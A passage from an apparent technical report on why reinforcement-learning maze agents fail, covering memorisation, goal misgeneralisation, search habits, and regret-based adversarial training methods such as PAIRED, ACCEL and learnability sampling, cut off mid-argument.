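| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The agents memorised 1,000 random mazes almost perfectly. With ordinary rewards, their training scores were always perfect, but their test scores ranged from −0.1 to 2.1. An agent with a perfect training score can therefore do anything from fail completely to succeed completely in new mazes.

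However, an agent that can memorise its training mazes doesn't necessarily do so. The agents trained in 10,000 ordinary mazes got perfect scores in new ones, so they must have learned a general rule.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two common safeguards against memorisation, which are starting the agent in a random place and sometimes making the simulator repeat the agent's previous action (sticky actions). Agents that did badly in new mazes still scored well in their training mazes with either safeguard or both. Testing with random starts is therefore a poor substitute for testing in new mazes. The same concern applies to the results of Mirowski and colleagues, who moved the agent's starting place but tested it in the maze where it had trained.

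Cobbe and colleagues found that memorisation was especially persistent in mazes. They built square mazes with sides of 3 to 25 cells and gave the agent a view of the 9 by 9 cells around it, 500 steps to reach the goal, and an LSTM for memory. They reported a sizeable gap between training and test scores even with 20,000 training mazes. Their detailed results, which appear to be percentages of mazes solved, show how many it took to close the gap:

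| Training mazes | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 32,000 | 98.6 | 93.1 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.8 | 99.4 |

In Cobbe and colleagues' platform game, CoinRun, agents with the same type of image network but no LSTM, trained on 16,000 levels, scored almost as well on the test (97.8) as on those levels (98.0). The researchers suggest that generalisation is harder in mazes because agents must remember past experience, and they question how well LSTMs suit the task.

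An agent trained in a few thousand mazes may well have memorised many of them, but memorisation is a poor explanation for the failures of an agent that trains in a new maze every episode. Such an agent can have a test score of 99.4 and still fail on layouts that the maze generator rarely or never produces.

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, show what happens when a memorised route stops working. AlphaZero, best known for playing chess and Go, combines a neural network with planning. Before each move, it simulates many possible sequences of actions and arranges them in a tree. The network suggests actions and estimates how good each resulting situation is. To decide which action a to simulate next, the planner picks the one with the highest value of

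Q(a) + C × π(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average value found so far after taking action a, π(a) is the probability the network gives that action, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the current situation, and n(a) is the number of those that took action a. The constant C controls how much the planner explores.

The mazes were 8 by 8 grids with the start in the top-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. Two horizontal walls lay between them, each with a gap at one end. Tamassia and Böhmer trained the agent with one gap on the left and the other on the right, then moved the gaps. When they swapped both gaps, standard AlphaZero failed, even with a relatively large planning budget.

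The agent failed even though its planner simulated the changed maze correctly. The network still gave high values to situations near the old gap, so the planner kept returning there. Each simulated bump into the new wall lowered the estimated value only through the 5% per-step discount, so halving it took 14 bumps.

Tamassia and Böhmer solved both swapped mazes by changing how the agent planned, without retraining the network. They set C to zero, which makes the search deeper, kept part of the planning tree from one move to the next, and stopped the planner from returning to a situation it had already visited on the same simulated path. Without this last change, performance fell to nearly zero. Even with a tree of 512 simulated situations, the search never got past the obstacle.

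This experiment shows that a small change to a maze can make a memorised policy fail, even when the agent also has an accurate simulator of the new maze. It doesn't show that navigation agents usually memorise routes. This network could only memorise them, because its only input was the agent's coordinates and it couldn't detect that a wall had changed. An agent that sees the walls could in principle react to the change.

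### Reaching the goal without a map

An agent can do well in new mazes without remembering where anything is if it explores quickly. Dhiman and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish exploring from using what the agent had found. They trained a simplified version of the agent from Mirowski and colleagues that kept its recurrent memory. They used the same kind of DeepMind Lab task, in which the agent makes repeated trips to one goal during each 1,200-step episode.

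Their first measure compares the time the agent takes to find the goal with the average time it takes to return. If the agent reaches the goal N times, first at step τ₁ and last at step τ_N, then

latency ratio = (N − 1) × τ₁ / (τ_N − τ₁).

The second measure covers only the trips after the first arrival:

distance inefficiency = (total distance travelled) / (total length of the shortest routes).

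Suppose an agent first reaches the goal at step 300 and returns to it at steps 400, 500 and 600. Each return takes 100 steps, so its latency ratio is 300 / 100 = 3. If it travelled 90 cells on the three return trips and the shortest routes add up to 60, its distance inefficiency is 90 / 60 = 1.5.

A latency ratio near 1 can mean that the agent learned nothing from its first visit, or that it already knew where the goal was. We can tell these apart by checking whether the goal moved between episodes. Dhiman and colleagues tested five levels of randomisation on ten maps:

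| Start | Goal | Training maps | Latency ratio | Distance inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 1 | About 1 expected | About 1 |
| Random | Fixed | 1 | About 1 expected | About 1 |
| Fixed | Random | 1 | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| Random | Random | 1 | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| Random | Random | 1,000 | About 1 | Large |

When the goal was fixed, the agents took close to the shortest route, which they could learn during training. When the goal was random but the map was familiar, they returned to the goal faster than they had first found it, but not by the shortest route. Agents trained on 1,000 maps returned to the goal no faster than they had first reached it.

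The agents had the same problem on familiar maps. For the last row, Dhiman and colleagues tested them on ten of the 1,000 maps they had trained on, so unfamiliarity can't explain why they failed to use what they had found. It seems that these agents never learned to use maps in general, and that the agents trained on a single map learned that map.

If anything, the latency ratio would overstate map use. An agent that wandered at random would average slightly above 1, because an unusually long first search raises the average ratio by more than an unusually short one lowers it. An average of about 1 therefore suggests little map use, and an average only slightly above 1 would be weak evidence that an agent uses a map.

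Dhiman and colleagues then put the agents trained on 1,000 maps in two simple mazes, each with two routes to the goal. In the "Square" map, the agents set off in whatever direction they were facing and took the shorter route 50.4% of the time. The "Goal" map has a junction where the choice doesn't depend on the agent's initial direction, and there they took the shorter route 42.6% of the time, with a wide spread of 35.1 percentage points. Both results are close to what an agent would get by choosing at random.

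For comparison, suppose a player makes six trips in an episode, guesses which route is shorter on the first, and remembers the answer for the other five. If they could tell where they were after each restart, they would take the shorter route on 5.5 of the six trips on average, or 92%.

The agents still reached the goal in these mazes, though, so this failure differs from the one in DeepMind's maze study. Not using a map makes an agent slow, but it doesn't explain why an agent would never reach the goal.

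Other agents do seem to remember where they have been. Banino and colleagues' agent took newly opened shortcuts and returned to goals quickly in mazes it had never seen. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025), agents with recurrent networks first took long routes through random 10 by 10 mazes, then switched to shorter routes in the same maze. Networks without gates to control what enters memory rarely did this. According to the paper, such behaviour doesn't prove that the network represents direction and distance. An agent could shorten its route by remembering which turns had wasted time.

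### A search habit that suits typical mazes

Dhiman and colleagues suggest that reward on unseen maps levelled off after 100 training maps because the agents had learned an "average-exploration strategy", a way of searching that works reasonably well across the generator's mazes. They didn't test this directly, but it fits the agents' behaviour in the Square map. Removing the apples or the random wall textures made no significant difference, so the agents weren't relying on either to find their way.

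Following a wall is a simple example of such a habit. In mazes from the textbook depth-first generator, all the walls are connected, so an agent that always keeps a wall on its right eventually visits every corridor and finds the goal.

The same agent can fail in a very simple maze, such as a square corridor around a free-standing block with the goal in a niche in the block. If the agent starts with its right side to the outer wall, it will circle the corridor forever, whereas a person would look into the niche on the first lap. Removing walls from a complicated maze could easily create this layout.

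Dhiman and colleagues subtracted 0.2 points when an agent touched a wall, to discourage agents from following walls early in training. But wall-following is only an example of how a habit can fail, and DeepMind's agents may have had quite different habits.

Training can favour a habit like this even if the network is capable of something better. Suppose an agent that finds the goal scores 1 minus a hundredth of the steps it took, and an agent that doesn't find it scores 0. The wall-follower takes 40 steps in ordinary mazes and never finds the goal in mazes with a free-standing block. A more careful searcher takes 45 steps in every maze. If a proportion q of the training mazes contain such a block, the average scores are

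wall-follower: 0.60 × (1 − q)

careful searcher: 0.55.

With one such maze in 1,000, the wall-follower averages 0.599, well above the careful searcher. The careful searcher does better only if q is above 8.3%, or about one maze in twelve. An algorithm that maximises average reward would therefore be right to choose the wall-follower, even though its worst case is worse. More training on the same mix of mazes wouldn't change this, and neither would a larger network, unless it made the careful search faster.

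This explanation also predicts that different agents will share failures. Networks with different architectures face the same trade-off when trained on the same kinds of mazes, so they may learn similar behaviors.

### Heading for the wrong place

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) study agents that keep their skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal. They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

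In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to find cheese in 100,000 generated mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese to a random place, the agent ignored it and went to the top-right corner.

The cheese was always in the corner during training, so the agent earned the same reward whether its goal was to reach the cheese or the corner. Which goal it learns then depends on which is easier to learn with the given network and training algorithm, and adding more mazes of the same kind doesn't help.

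Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. As the region grew, the agent found cheese elsewhere in the maze more often, but it still favoured the corner until the region was quite large. Training can therefore mislead an agent even when the reward is not always in the same place.

The agent can also mistake another object for the goal because of how it looks. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The intended goal could have been either "yellow things" or "lines", and the training didn't distinguish between them.

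In CoinRun, where the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, agents learned to run to the end and often missed a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. That share is much smaller than the one in twelve in the wall-following example, probably because an agent that goes for the coin loses nothing in ordinary levels. Another proposed remedy is training for minimax regret.

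To distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a capability failure formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One assumes that the agent is pursuing some goal R, and the other that it is following a fixed rule d that maps each observation to an action:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals

p_rule(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible rules.

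The weights η represent how plausible each goal or rule is before anyone sees the path. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it gets a low reward and p_agent is higher than p_rule on average.

The researchers tried this on paths they generated themselves in a 20 by 20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent with a goal. The probability was 6.7% for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for most mazes a tester would have to judge by looking at the paths.

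### Using constructed mazes to tell the explanations apart

The four explanations predict different behaviour, so a tester can build mazes to distinguish them. The table shows the behaviour each one predicts if it is the agent's only problem.

| Explanation | New maze from the training generator | Simple maze that the generator almost never makes | What the agent does there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised mazes | Often fails | Often fails | Follows a route that suited a training maze, or wanders |
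| No use of a map | Finds the goal but returns no faster | Usually finds the goal eventually | Searches the same places again after each restart |
| Unsuitable search habit | Succeeds | Fails if the habit never leads to the goal | Repeats a route that misses the goal |
| Wrong goal | Succeeds if the goal is in its usual place or has its usual appearance | Fails if the goal is somewhere else or looks different | Goes efficiently to the wrong place or object |

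A tester would naturally start with new mazes from the generator, because an agent that does well in them hasn't just memorised its training mazes. The tester can then take a constructed maze where the agent fails and change one thing at a time.

Starting the agent right next to the goal tests its memory separately from its ability to search. After the agent reaches the goal once, the simulator moves it back to the original starting place. If the agent then returns to the goal quickly, it can remember the location, and its problem was finding the goal in the first place. If it gets lost again, its memory or its use of that memory is also at fault.

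Putting the goal in plain view helps distinguish an agent that searches badly from one that has learned the wrong objective. If the agent only searches badly, it should walk straight to a goal it can see, but if it has learned the wrong objective, it may walk past the goal, as the CoinRun agents did with the coin.

Langosco and colleagues used a similar approach to test whether their CoinRun agent had learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. They built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. They couldn't have told these goals apart from the score alone, because the agent misses the coin either way.

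More than one explanation can apply to the same agent. For example, the wall-follower would eventually escape its loop if it remembered where it had been and tried something else. Its failure therefore involves both a habit of following walls and a lack of memory, and fixing either might be enough for it to escape.

### What this means for DeepMind's agents

Memorisation is the least likely explanation for the failures that Ruderman and colleagues found. Kohli and colleagues reported that random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high probability of failure. If those samples were new mazes, the agents had learned something that worked well across the mazes the generator produces.

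Not using a map doesn't explain the failures well on its own either. An agent that wandered without memory should sometimes find the goal by chance in a maze with only a few walls. These agents fail almost every time, which suggests that something systematic keeps them away from the goal.

An unsuitable search habit fits the evidence best. It can explain why the agents failed reliably, kept failing after the researchers removed walls, and failed in ways that transferred between architectures. But learning the wrong goal could produce the same pattern. If the goal was usually at the end of a dead end in training, and the agents learned to look for dead ends instead of the goal, they might fail in a simple maze without dead ends. Agents with different architectures could easily learn the same wrong goal.

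Failure probabilities don't show what the agent did before time ran out, and both explanations predict the same results for transfer and wall removal. The roles of map use, search habits and wrong goals in these agents are therefore still unclear. Testing them would require data on the agents' paths and return times, and trials in mazes with the goal in plain view.

It's also unclear how far the results from smaller agents apply to the DeepMind agent. Zhang and colleagues and Cobbe and colleagues used 2D grids, and Langosco and colleagues' agents had no memory. Dhiman and colleagues' setup was the closest to the DeepMind study's, with the same simulator and a recurrent agent with a first-person view, but their agent was a simplified version of a 2016 design.

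Some of the weaknesses depend on the amount of training or the design of the agent. The gap that Cobbe and colleagues found disappeared with enough training mazes, and later agents return to goals much faster than those of Dhiman and colleagues. RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily*, a conference magazine, reported in 2022 that agents without a built-in map had reached 100% success at navigating to a given point after large-scale training. But this was in an idealised version where the agent always knows its exact position, which removes much of the need for memory. The magazine described the version with noisy sensors and movements as unsolved.

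The arguments about search habits and wrong goals don't depend on the size of the agent. If a habit earns more on average, a better optimiser will find it more reliably. And if two goals earn the same reward in every training maze, the agent can't tell from training in those mazes which one its designers meant. A larger agent might happen to learn the right goal, but its average score on the same mazes wouldn't show whether it had.

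## Whether training on adversarial instances removes the failures

Adversarial training means continuing or repeating an agent's training with instances on which a search found that it fails. Its plainest form is a loop:

1. Search for instances on which the current agent fails.
2. Check that they are solvable and add them to the training set.
3. Continue training the agent on the enlarged set, or train a new one.
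4. Search again, this time against the retrained agent.

Ruderman and colleagues tried adding the mazes they had found to training, and Biagiola and Tonella's agents learned to complete every configuration they had previously failed. Fixing known failures does not show that an agent has no others. Suppose a search finds 200 failures, all in mazes with a free-standing block, and misses a second weakness in large open halls. After retraining, the agent solves all 200 mazes. It may have memorised them, since Zhang and colleagues' agents memorised 1,000. Success in new mazes with free-standing blocks would rule that out, but the agent would still get lost in open halls, which neither test includes. Finding that weakness would require another search on the retrained agent.

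The search for failures in the retrained agent should be at least as thorough as the first search, because a shorter one could find fewer failures even if the agent hadn't improved. It can also find new weaknesses, since retraining changes the agent's behaviour in other mazes too. In the board game Go, researchers have found new ways to beat programs that had been trained against earlier attacks.

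The effect of training also depends on how often the added mazes appear. In the wall-following example, the careful searcher did better on average only if more than one maze in twelve contained a free-standing block. If only one training maze in 100 had such a block, wall-following would still be the better policy on average, and a good training algorithm would keep it.

### Training for the smallest maximum regret

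Minimax regret avoids having to choose these proportions by hand. Training for minimax regret looks for the policy whose largest regret, or shortfall from the best achievable score, is as small as possible over all instances x in the allowed set X:

min over π of [max over x in X of regret(π, x)].

Suppose policy A always succeeds in ordinary mazes and always fails in odd ones, while policy B succeeds 95% of the time in both. Odd mazes make up 0.1% of the mazes the generator produces. Each success scores 1, and a perfect player would always succeed.

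| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Score in ordinary mazes | 1 | 0.95 |
| Score in odd mazes | 0 | 0.95 |
| Average score | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| Largest regret | 1 | 0.05 |

Ordinary training selects A because its average is higher, while minimax regret selects B, whose score is never more than 0.05 below the best possible.

Training for minimax regret is usually set up as a game between the agent and a maze designer, a program that picks training mazes where the agent's regret is high. If the agent plays A, the designer produces more odd mazes. Once odd mazes make up more than 5% of training, B has the higher average on the training mazes, so ordinary reinforcement learning will favour it. This process therefore reaches a suitable proportion of odd mazes even if nobody knows they exist.

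Policy B fails 50 times as often as policy A on mazes from the original generator, so A is the better choice for a user who will rarely meet an odd maze. If some policy always succeeds in both kinds of maze, it is best by either standard and there is no trade-off.

Dennis and colleagues proved a more general version of this last point. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, a minimax regret policy will too, as long as the gap between the lowest score for success and the highest score for failure is larger than the range of scores within either group.

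Common maze rewards don't meet this condition. An agent might score 1 − T/250 for reaching the goal in T steps and 0 for not reaching it, so a very slow success scores barely more than a failure. Suppose one agent always arrives, but so slowly that it scores 0.1 in a short maze where 0.95 is possible, a regret of 0.85. Another agent is quick in short mazes but never finds the goal in a long maze where the best possible score is 0.3, so its regret there is 0.3. If its regret is no higher elsewhere, the second agent ranks better under minimax regret, even though it fails in a maze that the first one solves. A reward that scores a slow success much higher than a failure would better suit someone who cares mainly about arriving.

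### PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains three networks together. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to improve. The antagonist is another agent, which they use to estimate the protagonist's regret. A designer network builds the mazes. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The designer starts with an empty grid. It places the agent's starting point, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time. It sees the whole grid, and it also receives some random numbers so that it can build a different maze each time.
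2. Both agents run several times in the finished maze.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The training procedure rewards the designer and the antagonist for high estimated regret, and the protagonist for low estimated regret.

For example, if the antagonist's best score is 0.9 and the protagonist averages 0.2, the designer receives 0.7. It receives nothing for a maze that both agents solve equally well or that neither can solve. As the protagonist learns the easy mazes, the designer has to find harder ones, and the routes that the protagonist could complete grew longer throughout training. When the designer only tried to lower the protagonist's score, those routes stayed about as long as with randomly placed obstacles.

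Dennis and colleagues then tested the protagonists in layouts that people had designed to be difficult. PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials in a layout called Labyrinth and 18% in one called Maze. Agents trained against the score-lowering designer succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random obstacles failed every trial in both.

### ACCEL

A later method does without a designer network. In prioritised level replay (PLR), a program generates random mazes, estimates the agent's regret in each, stores those with the highest estimates and trains the agent on them. This works better than PAIRED in practice, but it can't build on a useful maze once it has found one. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, added that ability in a method called ACCEL. In their maze experiments, which used grids of 15 by 15 cells, it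 worked roughly like this:

1. Start with empty rooms and keep a store of up to 4,000 mazes.
2. About 80% of the time, take a maze from the store and train the agent on it. Otherwise, generate a new maze and run the agent in it without training.
3. After training on a stored maze, make five random edits to it, such as adding a block, removing one or moving the goal.
4. Run the agent in the edited maze without training, and store the maze if the estimated regret is high enough.

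This resembles the local search that Ruderman and colleagues ran, except that the agent keeps learning during the search. It relies on a similar assumption, that a small change to a maze usually changes the agent's regret only a little. Halfway through the usual amount of training, ACCEL agents solved 79% of test mazes on average, compared with 58% for a version that replaced the edited mazes with extra random ones.

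The table gives the percentage of trials in which fully trained agents succeeded, averaged over five training runs of each method. The last column is the mean over 12 test layouts. Parker-Holder and colleagues took the figures for PAIRED and the score-lowering designer from earlier work, in which the agents had trained for longer.

| Training method | Four Rooms | Labyrinth | Maze | All 12 layouts |
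|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer that lowers the score | 14 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| PAIRED | 46 | 45 | 2 | 39 |
| Random mazes | 77 | 45 | 43 | 62 |
| PLR | 64 | 55 | 54 | 71 |
| ACCEL, starting from random mazes | 90 | 97 | 52 | 88 |
| ACCEL, starting from empty rooms | 72 | 86 | 72 | 90 |

Agents trained on random mazes failed every trial in Labyrinth and Maze in the original study, but here they do better than PAIRED agents. PAIRED's advantage therefore depended on details of the comparison, possibly including how many blocks the random generator placed. ACCEL's lead over PLR in the overall mean is statistically significant.

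Four Rooms is a simple layout in which the agent can usually reach the goal by a nearly straight path. ACCEL agents whose training started from empty rooms solved several complicated layouts in every trial, but they succeeded in Four Rooms only 72% of the time, less often than agents trained on random mazes. The reason isn't clear from the success rates, but the result looks similar to the maze study, where agents that could handle complicated mazes got lost in simple ones.

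Results also varied widely between training runs. The average solve rate of 72% in Maze has a standard error of 24 points, which suggests that some runs produced an agent that nearly always solved it and others produced one that almost never did.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested the same agents, which had trained only on grids of 15 by 15 cells, in much larger mazes. In 51 by 51 mazes, with a limit of over 5,000 steps, ACCEL agents succeeded 53% of the time and PLR agents 25%, while agents trained by the other methods failed. In 101 by 101 mazes, ACCEL's success rate fell to 8% when it started from empty rooms and 7% when it started from random mazes, compared with 4% for both PLR and random training.

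The successful agents in the 51 by 51 mazes approximately followed the left-hand rule, keeping a wall on their left. This rule works in those mazes but would fail in the square corridor with a free-standing block described earlier, so agents may succeed in a huge maze by using a rule that could fail in a much smaller one.

### What the theory guarantees

The theoretical case for these methods assumes that training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the designer could do better by changing only its own strategy. If it does, and the designer maximises regret, the agent has a minimax regret policy, meaning that its highest regret across the allowed mazes is as low as any policy can achieve. Even a perfect search of those mazes could not find a failure with regret above this limit.

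The guarantee applies only to the stated set. If the set consists of 15 by 15 mazes, an agent at equilibrium could still fail in every 51 by 51 maze.

PAIRED's guarantee also requires the designer and the antagonist to be jointly as effective as possible against the protagonist. Without that condition, Dennis and colleagues could show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze, which doesn't rule out weaknesses that both share.

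Beukman and colleagues point out that a finite game always has an equilibrium, but that training may never reach it and it is hard to tell when it has. In practice, researchers train for a fixed number of steps and test the result.

### Failures that the estimates miss

The guarantee also depends on knowing the agent's regret, which PLR and ACCEL can only estimate. They do this with the network's own predictions of the score still to come. One estimate, called positive value loss, measures how much better than predicted the episode went and counts anything worse than predicted as zero. Another, called maximum Monte Carlo, is

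(1/T) × Σ [R_max − V(o_t)],

where R_max is the agent's highest score so far in that maze, V(o_t) is the predicted score at step t, and the sum runs over all T steps of the episode.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these estimates pick useful layouts. The study used JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot finds its way to a goal using laser distance readings. Rutherford and colleagues collected 2,500 layouts that a trained agent solved at rates from 0% to 100%, then compared each layout's success rate with its estimated regret. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, although true regret should fall. Positive value loss was weakly related to how much the agent could still learn from a layout, but it varied so much that layouts the agent had already mastered often got high scores. Rutherford and colleagues think the problem comes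 from the agent's score predictions, which are hard to make when most of the layout is out of sight.

They proposed choosing mazes by "learnability" instead. If the agent solves a maze with probability p, its learnability is

p × (1 − p).

A maze's learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent solves it half the time. The Sampling for Learnability method typically draws 5,000 random mazes, runs the agent in them and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent then trains on a mixture of half these mazes and half new random ones, and the method repeats the selection at regular intervals.

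Learnability is a sensible measure for choosing training mazes, but it misses the worst failures. The table shows each measure's value for a solvable maze, assuming that success scores 1, failure scores 0 and the agent's predictions are perfectly accurate.

| Agent's success rate | True regret | Maximum Monte Carlo | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
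| 90% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret is highest in mazes the agent never solves, but the other two measures are zero there. Maximum Monte Carlo is zero because the agent's best score and its expected score are both 0. Positive value loss would also be zero, since no episode goes better than predicted. Ruderman and colleagues found mazes of this kind, where failure was almost certain. Training that selects mazes by these two measures would mostly skip such mazes, unless the agent occasionally solved one or learned what it needed from other mazes.

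These measures ignore such mazes because they cannot distinguish a maze the agent has never solved from an unsolvable one. In a grid maze, a route planner can make that distinction. As a benchmark, Rutherford and colleagues restricted training to solvable layouts and chose those with the highest failure rates. This was the only method to match theirs in both of their single-robot tests. When they allowed unsolvable layouts, the same rule worked badly because it selected those first. A solvability check may therefore be worthwhile for mazes, although it is much harder to do in many other tasks.

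Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, studied mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random layouts the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only route and the agent must fetch the key first. These layouts are much harder, and the usual estimates tend to miss them.

Mead and colleagues estimate regret from moments when the agent had a good chance of succeeding and wasted it. Suppose the agent's predicted score is 0.3 at the start of an episode. Halfway through, it reaches a place where its predicted score is 0.8, then wanders off and fails. If these predictions are accurate and the environment isn't random, a score of at least 0.8 was possible, apart from a small discount for the time taken. The agent's regret in that maze is therefore at least about 0.5, and this can be estimated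 even from a failed episode.

The predictions can be too optimistic, which would give unsolvable mazes a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any maze the agent has never solved. Their estimate is better than the older measures at finding mazes the agent rarely solves, but like those measures, it excludes mazes the agent has never solved.

Mead and colleagues also changed how the designer network works. In PAIRED, the designer places dozens of blocks and gets a single reward at the end, so it has trouble learning which blocks mattered. Their designer builds each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it and gets a reward for that part. They report that this designer and their new estimate together outperform existing methods, particularly in large mazes. A maze built this way would not count as an adversarial instance under this report's definition,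 because its layout depends on what the agent does, but that doesn't matter for training.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses learnability to select training environments, and *DiscoGen* (2026), a collection of tasks on inventing machine learning algorithms, builds its environment design task on Rutherford and colleagues' learnability-based method. The shift to learnability makes sense given Rutherford and colleagues' results, but it gives up the theoretical guarantee, which depends on the designer maximising regret.

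### Why exact regret can stall training

Even if regret were known exactly, minimizing the maximum regret would not ensure that an agent learns to solve ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues describe T-shaped mazes in which the agent can't tell whether the goal is on the left or the right, so no policy can get its maximum regret below 1. They imagine a training set that mixes these T-mazes with ordinary mazes, in which reaching the goal scores 0.9 and failing scores 0. Regret in an ordinary maze is then at most 0.9, so an agent that guesses in the T-mazes has a maximum regret of 1 whether it solves all the ordinary mazes or none of them, and the two outcomes are equally good under minimax regret.

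A designer that maximises regret would keep choosing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn. Beukman and colleagues confirmed this by running PLR with exact regret values. The agent trained almost exclusively on T-mazes and did poorly in ordinary mazes.

In another experiment, the agent had to pull the one correct lever out of 64. Sometimes it could see which lever was correct. Other times it had to guess, and the rewards and penalties were ten times as large. PLR trained the agent almost entirely on guessing, and the agent then did hardly better than chance even when it could see the correct lever.

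ReMiDi trains the agent in stages. Once the agent is doing as well as it can in the mazes with the highest regret, the designer may choose only mazes that the agent can tell apart from those. Training then changes the agent's behaviour only in situations that didn't arise in the earlier mazes, so the agent keeps what it has learned. With ReMiDi, the agent learned to solve ordinary mazes and always pulled the correct lever when it could see which one it was.

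Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to produce stalling. They say it has had little effect on many earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret are imprecise. Better estimates could therefore make stalling more common, so a method that corrects the errors Rutherford and colleagues found may also need something like ReMiDi.

### Learning the right goal

Training for minimax regret may also help when an agent navigates well but to the wrong goal, like the mouse that goes to the corner instead of the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek et al.) compares it with ordinary training for average performance.

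Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 0.1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. Real training never finds exactly the best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may well stop at the policy of always going to the corner. There is a proof that ordinary training can always end this way if the mazes that reveal the wrong goal are rarer than the error that training tolerates, but it does not show that this outcome is likely.

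The same mouse does badly under minimax regret because the designer can move the cheese far from the corner, where the mouse's regret may be close to 1. If the agent can see the whole maze, some policy has zero regret in every allowed maze. An agent whose maximum regret is within 0.01 of the smallest possible therefore scores within 0.01 of the best in each of them, and does well however often the cheese is away from the corner. The guarantee is weaker when the agent sees only part of the maze, because some regret may be unavoidable.

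The argument assumes that the designer can move the cheese and that the reward still correctly favours the cheese after it is moved. If every available training maze has the cheese in the corner, minimax regret cannot distinguish an agent that seeks the cheese from one that seeks the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested agents in grid worlds. Those trained with regret-based methods pursued the wrong goal less often than those trained on random mazes, but still did in some cases. The more advanced methods did better. These results are consistent with the theory, since the methods only approximate minimax regret, and are good evidence that adversarial training can correct a wrong goal as well as a poor search strategy.

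### Hard mazes and fresh searches

An agent can do well in mazes that people consider difficult and still have weaknesses that a search would find. Tests after adversarial training therefore support different conclusions, depending on what picks the mazes:

| Test | What picks the mazes | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Old failures | The search before retraining | The agent can now solve those mazes |
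| New mazes of the same kinds | A generator for those kinds | The agent has learned to handle the known weaknesses |
| Hand-designed mazes | People | The agent copes with layouts that people thought of |
| Worst mazes in a random sample | The agent's results in many random mazes | Bad failures are uncommon on that generator |
| Fresh search | A search against the finished agent | That search, with that much effort, finds no failure |

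The results above for PAIRED and ACCEL come from hand-designed layouts and from mazes generated without regard to the agent. Rutherford and colleagues argue that such tests don't measure worst-case robustness, which is the main claim made for these methods. They sampled 10,000 random solvable mazes, ran each agent ten times in every maze, and selected the mazes where that agent did worst. They then reran the agent in those mazes and reported only the new results.

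In Minigrid, the grid world that most of this research uses, agents trained by most of the methods did about equally well in hand-designed mazes. But in their own worst mazes, agents trained with Sampling for Learnability did significantly better than the rest. In single-robot JaxNav, the methods had similar average success rates but again differed in the worst layouts. The improvement there lowered the average little, if at all, unlike in the example of policies A and B.

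This test is much closer to a worst-case test than a set of hand-designed mazes is, but because it is random, it can miss very rare kinds of maze that a directed search could build.

Samvelyan's MADRID ran a directed search of this kind against a trained football agent. Samvelyan also developed MAESTRO, a regret-based training method that chooses both opponents and environments, and tested its agents on hand-designed arenas and Formula 1 tracks. Running a search like MADRID against agents trained with a method like MAESTRO would measure how much of their robustness remains when the tests adapt to them.

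For maze agents, the fresh search should differ from the one used in training. ACCEL agents have already trained on mazes found through small edits and positive value loss, so a second search of the same kind would probably miss the same weaknesses. A search that measures the failure rate directly, and uses a route planner to discard unsolvable mazes, could target the near-certain failures that estimates such as positive value loss miss. The same search, with the same number of runs, should also be applied to an agent trained on random mazes to show whether adversarial training has made failures harder to find.

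The left-hand rule suggests first testing ACCEL's agents in the square corridor with a free-standing block. This would take little effort and show whether agents that can cross a 51 by 51 maze still fail in a simple one.

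## What the failures imply for reported results

A report that an agent navigates as well as people can be accurate about the scores and still lead readers to expect too much of the agent. The argument that such reports overstate what agents can do has three premises:

1. A report says that an agent navigates at least as well as people.
2. Navigating at least as well as people includes solving simple mazes that any competent person solves.
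3. The agent reliably fails in some mazes of that kind.

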